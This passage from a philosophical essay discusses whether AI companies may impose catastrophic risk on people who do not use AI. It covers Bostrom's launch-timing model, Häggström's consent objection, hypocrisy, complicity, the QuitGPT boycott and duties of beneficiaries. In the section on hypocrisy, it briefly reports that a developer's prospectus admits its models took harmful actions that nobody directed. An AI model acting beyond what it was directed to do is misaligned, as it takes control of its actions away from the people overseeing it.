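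His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, people might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they live, which gives an average of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy as long as:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

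This is true if *x* is below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the size of the gain. If superintelligence gave people 60 years instead of 40, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at a 97% risk. In most of his models people can also wait while researchers make AI safer. He finds that waiting is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than the number of people who die in the meantime would justify. In his basic version of this model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to:

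(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ is the annual death rate now (1/40), *m*₁ is the annual death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk is about 19%. Starting from a risk of 50%, it would take a little over nine years to reach that level. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel out.

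In his more detailed models, the best strategy is often to move quickly until companies can build AGI, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers could make the fastest progress on safety during the pause because they could study the actual system.

The argument matters especially for non-users, because Bostrom thinks people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch. They have less time to wait and less to lose. Poor people also tend to have fewer years left than rich people, even though poor countries have younger populations. If we give extra weight to the worst off, as many people think we should, the case for moving quickly becomes stronger. On this view, slowing AI down to protect Esther may take away her best chance of a long life.

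Bostrom's argument seriously challenges the view that non-users would obviously be better off without AI, but it depends on whether the cures would reach Esther. He sets aside most questions about who would benefit, including whether people in the country that leads AI development would gain more than others. Two-thirds of people in low-income countries still don't use the internet, so we can't assume that they would soon get treatments for ageing.

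If they would, such a cure could well be indispensable in Klosko's sense. People once lived without antibiotics, but we now expect any decent health system to provide them, and a treatment that prevented most deaths would probably come to seem just as necessary. Still, Esther would owe nothing for the cure until she received it. By then the companies would already have taken the risk, and she might be able to pay the debt in money.

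Bostrom also doubts that systems slightly less capable than AGI would quickly reduce deaths, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people worldwide. So even on his account, neither today's AI nor the next few models would give Esther the benefit that is supposed to justify the danger.

### Critics of the surgery analogy

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper considers only people alive today, and mostly how long and how well they live rather than what they want. Many people also care about future generations. He suspects that an ordinary person wouldn't accept a 20% chance, or even a 1% chance, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000.

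This is a guess, but a point Bostrom makes supports it somewhat. He grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, although the simple model treats that as an even bet. When he accounts for this caution in later models, the recommended delays are somewhat longer, but he finds that the overall picture doesn't change much.

A defender of the gamble could say that people are confused about what they want and would choose it if they thought clearly. Häggström calls this paternalism. He isn't against all paternalism, but he objects to taking a large chance of killing people to give them very long lives. He also complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent".

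The surgery analogy makes this omission stand out. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life still can't operate if the patient refuses. Patients can also make different choices, so a man with months to live can have the operation while a healthy woman of 25 waits for a safer one. Superintelligence would be a single operation on everybody. If it went wrong, it would kill people who had refused it or wanted to wait.

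*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* should not be read as a claim that companies may go ahead. Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he warns at the start of the online version that it leaves out other important factors. When the paper was discussed on the forum LessWrong, a critic predicted that people would quote it in support of speeding up AI, even though its calculations assume away almost all of the moral and practical problems. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that the paper's approach is one possible part of a more plausible view, not the view he would adopt all things considered.

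The paper shows that delay also harms people, and that a risk worth refusing in a healthy world might be worth taking in one where everyone is dying. But even if the risk were worth taking, it would not follow that non-users owe it to the companies to tolerate it.

### If societies come to depend on AI

Non-users may one day depend on AI even if they don't want to. Suppose that in 2040 Esther's clinic uses AI to diagnose patients and has no doctor who could diagnose them without it. Her power company and bank also rely on AI. Esther has never opened a chatbot, but she would fail the alternative test if it were based on how she would manage if AI disappeared tomorrow.

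We could also ask how she would have managed if the clinic had kept its doctors, which seems the fairer question when other people have created the need. If a company filled in every well in a village and then sold piped water, the villagers would need its pipes. They might have to pay for the water, but the company couldn't use their need as a reason for them to accept a dangerous reservoir above the village. Koltonski makes a similar exception for people who rely on a scheme because its members forced them to.

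People needed protection from violence before there were police, and Klosko thinks they couldn't get enough of it without a state. So although citizens who depend on the police may never learn to defend themselves, the state didn't create their need for protection. By contrast, if the clinic had a good doctor before it bought the AI system, Esther's need for the system came from the decision to replace him.

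People can come to depend on AI without anyone having done wrong. If AI diagnoses were better and cheaper, the doctor might have retired and nobody might have wanted to replace him. Esther would then have a real need that nobody had unfairly created, and she might well owe a share of the cost of keeping the system running. But that wouldn't oblige her to tolerate a company training a more dangerous model, because the clinic could keep using the system it already had.

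A need that arises in 2040 also can't justify a danger that companies imposed in 2026, when Esther could manage well without AI. If it could, a company could impose a danger on people first and justify it later by making itself hard to do without.

### A veto for everyone

If it were always wrong to put people in danger without their permission, any one person could veto an airport, a dam or a new railway, which would in effect forbid any project that affects many people. Häggström discusses this problem using a 2006 paper by Hansson. Hansson thinks that if some people have no veto, we shouldn't call the arrangement informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out".

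Häggström accepts that requiring consent from every person on Earth would amount to a ban on superintelligence, which he thinks may be asking too much. So the objection succeeds against anyone who says companies need each non-user's permission. But it doesn't help the defender, who set out to show that people had accepted the danger. If acceptance isn't necessary, the companies need some other justification, and the number of people who use their products doesn't provide one.

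One possible justification is that the risk is tiny. Häggström wouldn't object if a taxi driver made a manoeuvre with a one in 10³⁰ chance of killing his passengers, since crossing the street is far more dangerous. Much larger risks can still be small enough to impose for a good reason. But the number of people exposed also matters. A one in a million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and Häggström thinks a figure like that deserves serious weight, although he doesn't treat it as decisive. Hinton's estimate of the risk from AI, 10–20%, is at least 100,000 times higher than one in a million.

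Companies might instead appeal to Hansson's criterion, which requires a fair system of risk-taking that leaves each person better off. But this criterion is even harder to meet for Esther than for Maya, who at least gets a coding assistant.

A collective decision could also justify a risk that some people reject. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. AI users alone couldn't form that majority, because even if there were two billion of them and all voted in favour, they would be only about a quarter of the people alive.

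Governments could negotiate an agreement on AI without a global vote, which may seem so impractical that asking for one amounts to asking for a ban. They have negotiated treaties on nuclear testing and on chemicals that damage the ozone layer without one. An agreement among most of the world's governments would be worse than a vote, especially for people whose governments don't represent them, but it would give non-users some voice. An American election wouldn't give Esther a voice, even if the candidates talked only about AI.

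A majority's authority also has limits. If most people in a town want an airport and those near the runway object, the majority should still limit the noise, pay for soundproofing and buy out anyone whose house becomes unsafe. No payment would let Esther move away from an extinction risk, so a vote in favour would be easier to defend if the risk was small, developers had taken every reasonable precaution, and there was no safer way to get most of the same benefits.

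People who are dying could object to these conditions. They haven't consented to a delay, and some of them might live if AI arrived sooner. Bostrom warns that a ban could be dangerous too, because it might push development into secret programmes or require enforcement so strict that governments became more authoritarian. No option has everyone's consent, so delay also needs to be justified.

The dying have a strong claim to help, but it doesn't entitle their helpers to put everyone else in unlimited danger. An ambulance driver may go through a red light to save a patient, even though this puts other road users at some risk without their permission. She may do this because the danger is small, the patient needs her to hurry, and the public has agreed on emergency rules that protect everyone in turn. She still has to slow down at the junction, and she can't drive through a crowd, however ill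 her patient is.

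## Whether users lose the right to object, and what they owe to others

When Maya objects to AI development, people will often reply that she uses AI too, a reply Esther won't face. The reply can mean that Maya's objection is false, that she is a hypocrite with no standing to blame anyone, or that she has given up her claim to protection.

The truth of Maya's objection doesn't depend on what she pays for. *Tu Quoque?* (2002), a paper on replies of this kind, uses the example of physical exercise. Medical evidence settles whether exercise is healthy, so a doctor who never exercises can still be right about it. The evidence that AI is dangerous is likewise independent of Maya's habits. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic states in the first risk factor of its share prospectus that its models have taken harmful actions that nobody directed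 and may do so again. Maya's own use would count against her only if she made a claim about it, for instance that coding assistants never save anyone time.

### Hypocrisy and the standing to blame

The charge of hypocrisy is more serious. Philosophers use the term *standing* for a person's entitlement to blame someone. In *Casting the First Stone*, Cohen (2006) asks who has the standing to condemn terrorism, and separates this from the question of whether terrorism is wrong.

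A person accused of wrongdoing can deny the act, justify it or offer an excuse. He can also challenge his accuser instead of defending the act. According to Cohen, he can reply that the accuser has done the same thing or worse, or that she was involved in the act itself, perhaps because she ordered it or supplied the means. In both cases her condemnation may be true, but she is the wrong person to make it.

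Philosophers disagree about why hypocrites lose standing to blame others. One explanation is that a hypocrite blames others under a rule he won't apply to himself, and so fails to treat them as his equals. Another is that his conduct shows he doesn't care about the value he appeals to. On either explanation, inconsistency alone isn't enough to lose standing. A smoker who tells his son not to smoke, and admits that he should stop too, is applying the same rule to himself.

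Maya objects to companies training ever more powerful models. She has never trained one, so nobody can accuse her of doing what she objects to. They could if she condemned people for using AI. The charge that she is involved is stronger, because she helps to pay for what the companies do.

### Why a hypocrite keeps her claims

Suppose a burglar comes home to find that someone has burgled his house. If he complains about people who don't respect property, his neighbours will laugh. But he still owns his television, the police should still look for it, and the second burglar has wronged him.

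Losing the standing to blame is different from losing the claim. The first burglar still has a claim to his television, so someone who has never stolen anything can complain on his behalf, just as a neighbour who never flies can protest about airport noise. If he had given up that claim, for instance by leaving the television on the pavement with a sign saying "free", nobody would have anything to complain about. Likewise, if Maya were a hypocrite, other people could still object on her behalf.

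People do sometimes lose claims through their own conduct, and this is the best reply for the defender of the AI argument. An attacker can't complain if his victim hits back. But the victim may hit him only to stop the attack, and exposing Maya to a catastrophe doesn't stop her from harming anyone. Breaking a shared rule can also release others from it. A developer that breaks an agreement to slow down can hardly protest when its rivals speed up too, but Maya has broken no such agreement.

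### A journalist, an engineer and a customer

Suppose a journalist writes columns against the AI industry but uses AI to transcribe her interviews because her newspaper no longer pays typists. Her use of AI is irrelevant to a column arguing that developers are taking unjustified risks with everyone's lives. But if she writes that no decent person would use the technology, she is blaming readers for something she does herself, although the pressure at work gives her some excuse. The developers owe her the same duties whichever column she writes.

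An engineer at an AI company who signs a public warning like the employees' open letter of July 2026 is involved in the way Cohen describes, since he helps build what he warns about. If he calls his managers reckless, they may fairly ask why he still works for them. But warning people is different from blaming them. A ship's mechanic who reports that the boiler may burst is worth listening to because he works on it, even if some of the bad welding is his. The July signers also weren't making an exception of themselves, because they wanted tools for pacing the whole industry, which would restrain their own employers.

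Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is open to a similar retort. In September he called for companies to improve AI more slowly, and in November his company offered shares to the public, partly to finance further development, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow its development unless the rest of the industry does. The six-week delay Anthropic announced a month later suggests it will slow down a little on its own. Someone who would accept a rule if his rivals did isn't a hypocrite for waiting until they do, unless he blames them for moving no faster than he does.

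The engineer comes closest to having given up a claim to protection. He knows about the danger, takes a salary for work that adds to it, and could quit. If the danger threatened only the people who build AI, we might well say he had accepted it. But he would face the same danger if he quit, and he can't accept it on behalf of his children or his neighbours.

A customer can consistently want stricter rules. Many drivers support speed limits that will slow them down. Maya can keep her coding assistant and vote for a law that would delay the next one and raise its price, because the law would restrict her along with everyone else. Asking a developer to put safety before growth also fits what at least one developer says about its duties. Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1* (2026) that it must balance their financial interests against the best interests of people whom its conduct materially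 affects. A customer who makes this request is asking the company to strike that balance differently.

### What a subscription pays for

Customers paid Anthropic $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from its amended prospectus in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Much of what they pay goes into research. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in the first half of the year, when its revenue was $16.29 billion, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on computing to run its models for paying customers and, by the site's estimate, at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use.

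If we divide a $20 subscription in the same proportions, about $2.90 pays for the computing that customers use and at least $7.30 pays for training, research and internal use. These are averages over all customers, and most of the revenue comes from businesses. Grandhi (2026), in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test*, reports that nearly 12,000 large customers accounted for 74% of revenue in that period.

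Investors also pay for development. When Anthropic went public, they put in more than twice the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which Observer reports as $33.2 billion. But investors pay because they expect customers to pay more later, so subscriptions contribute more to development than the cash they bring in.

The figures for OpenAI are less certain because they come from unnamed people who know what the company told its investors. One of them put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) cites reports of a $10.9 billion operating loss. If both numbers are right, customers covered slightly less than half of OpenAI's costs.

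Such reports need caution. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources for an earlier claim that OpenAI's recurring revenue was approaching $70 billion a year. OpenAI has since told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, which also relies on unnamed sources. OpenAI and Anthropic also calculate revenue differently, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

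### Complicity

Paying for something doesn't by itself make a person complicit in it. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part made no difference. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew could have saved the city by staying home. It would still be strange to conclude that no crew was accountable. For Kutz, each airman's intention to do his part in a joint act connects him to the destruction.

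The engineer has this kind of intention, since his job is to help build more powerful models. So does a subscriber who pays because she wants a particular company to reach superintelligence first. Maya intends only to get her code written, so on Kutz's account she isn't an accomplice in training the next model just because some of her money pays for it.

This fits a common view that buying a lawful, useful product doesn't make the buyer answerable for its maker's other projects. There are good reasons for that view. If customers had to approve everything a seller did with their money, they would have to investigate the seller before buying even a loaf of bread. The company's managers choose its projects, and legislators can limit those projects for everyone at once, which works better than asking millions of shoppers to do it separately. Singling out subscribers would also be unfair, since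 AI companies depend just as much on electricians and landlords.

The view is less convincing when the customer knows where her money goes, the dangerous project is the next version of the product she is buying, and the law hasn't yet set limits. Those conditions give Maya a reason to consider the effects of her spending, but they don't make her responsible for what the company's managers decide without her.

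### Whether one customer makes a difference

Maya might say that her subscription makes no difference. If she pays Anthropic $60 a quarter, she provides about one 280-millionth of its revenue.

But a tiny effect can matter if the harm is large enough. We imagined earlier that her subscription raised the chance of catastrophe by one in ten billion. The risk to her alone was too small to outweigh the $360 a year she gains. Across eight billion people, however, it comes to 0.8 expected deaths, which is a large harm compared with the benefit of a coding assistant.

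The true figure could be thousands of times smaller, or her money could even reduce the danger by helping a careful developer overtake a reckless one. So the calculation shows that how little she pays doesn't settle whether she ought to cancel, but it doesn't show that she ought to.

Maya could also object that companies don't change their plans whenever one customer leaves. Perhaps a developer cuts back only after every 10,000 cancellations. Her cancellation would then have a one in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut, but that cut would be 10,000 times as large as one cancellation warrants. On average, her cancellation would have the same effect as if the developer had responded to her alone.

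This reply works only if the developer eventually responds. Anthropic has about $900 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Observer. Tom's Hardware found that Anthropic can't get out of many of its largest contracts unless the supplier fails to deliver or breaks the terms. A company that has to pay for the chips anyway might keep training models on them for years after many of its subscribers have left.

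### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

In late January 2026, young, left-leaning activists in the United States launched QuitGPT, a boycott by ChatGPT users, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. They objected to $25 million in donations that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had made to a group supporting President Trump, and to US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's use of a résumé-screening tool based on an OpenAI model.

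The boycott's organisers took their strategy from Scott Galloway, a marketing professor who argued that a fall in OpenAI's subscriptions could unsettle the stock market and so put pressure on the president. His own campaign asks people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from ten technology companies (Fortune, 2026). *Quit ChatGPT*, a column in The Guardian, argued that subscribers were complicit because they were bankrolling authoritarianism. The boycott grew after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and by June the organisers were also protesting against the company's power and future ambitions, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026). Catastrophic AI risk doesn't seem to have been their main concern.

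The organisers claimed that more than 2.5 million people took part, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. This number includes people who only promised to stop using the app or shared news of the boycott. If all 2.5 million had cancelled a $20 monthly subscription, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a quarter, or 1.5% of its reported revenue for the third quarter. The real loss was presumably much smaller. A commenter in the forum thread *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* points out that free users who leave may even save the company money, because it no longer has to answer their questions.

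On 28 February, ChatGPT uninstalls reportedly rose by 295% and downloads fell by 13%. These figures come from *2.5 Million People Boycotted ChatGPT. It Didn't Save a Single Job*, an article on Live in the Future, a little-known site that repeats data from elsewhere. The effect doesn't seem to have lasted. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users at the time of the boycott, and OpenAI had about 1.2 billion by September. PYMNTS relays reports that about 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT, slightly more than in the second quarter. We can't tell how much faster ChatGPT would have grown without the boycott.

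Many people evidently switched to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, whose downloads rose by 51% in a day. The switch made sense for people who objected to the Pentagon deal, since Anthropic had just refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons. It does much less for someone worried about catastrophe, because her money still goes to a company that trains frontier models. For a boycott to reduce that risk, customers would have to favour developers that accept limits, or stop using AI products.

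### What people owe when they benefit from a wrong

Even a user who is neither a hypocrite nor an accomplice might owe something to the people who bear the risks of AI. The political philosopher Daniel Butt argued in a 2007 article that people who benefit from an injustice can have duties to its victims, even if they did nothing wrong.

Suppose a factory owner illegally diverts a stream, which ruins one farm and happens to irrigate another. The second farmer is innocent, but if she condemns the diversion and keeps her whole bumper harvest while her neighbour goes hungry, it is hard to believe she takes the injustice seriously. In Butt's view, she should give up what she gained to compensate her neighbour, but she need not end up worse off than if nobody had touched the stream. The factory owner should pay first, so her duty matters most when he can't or won't.

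She could object, as Nozick did, that she never asked for the benefit, in her case the water. But the people with the loudspeakers in his example wanted repayment for a benefit they had chosen to provide, whereas her neighbour only wants back some of what he lost.

Butt's principle applies to AI most clearly when someone has already suffered an identifiable wrong. If a company unjustly used the retired engineer's forum answers and refuses to pay her, Maya may owe the engineer a little, because those answers improved Maya's coding assistant. A small levy on subscriptions would be a practical way to collect what users owe.

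Catastrophic AI risk is a harder case because the catastrophe hasn't happened. But if exposing people to the risk is wrong, Esther and other non-users have already been wronged. What Maya owes them then depends on how much of her benefit came from exposing them to that risk. A safe assistant might have been almost as useful to her, so she may have gained little from the danger. At most, she would owe her whole gain of $360 a year.

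Compensation of this size would do very little for non-users and would not reduce the danger they face. If each of ChatGPT's 100 million paying customers gained $360 a year and gave it all up, the total would be $36 billion a year, or $6 for each of six billion non-users.

Supporting regulation would be a better way to meet this duty, because it could reduce the danger itself. It also fits Butt's reasoning, since a person who thinks an injustice is happening and profits from it should want it to stop. Maya could do this with little effort or money, by voting for candidates who would limit the risk, telling her representatives that she would accept slower progress, or giving some of her $360 to people who work on the problem. The principle doesn't determine which rules she should support, and users who agree about the danger may disagree about whether a particular law would reduce it.

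If developers do nothing wrong by imposing the risk, perhaps because it is very small and they have taken every reasonable precaution, then users owe non-users nothing under Butt's principle. Users still owe non-users caution in their own use of AI. Someone who gives an AI agent her passwords and lets it run unsupervised overnight may harm strangers, so she has to take care, as a driver does, whether or not she gains anything.

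Maya can therefore meet her obligations without giving up her coding assistant. But if she says the danger is unjust and then opposes a law against it because her subscription would cost more, people can fairly accuse her of hypocrisy.
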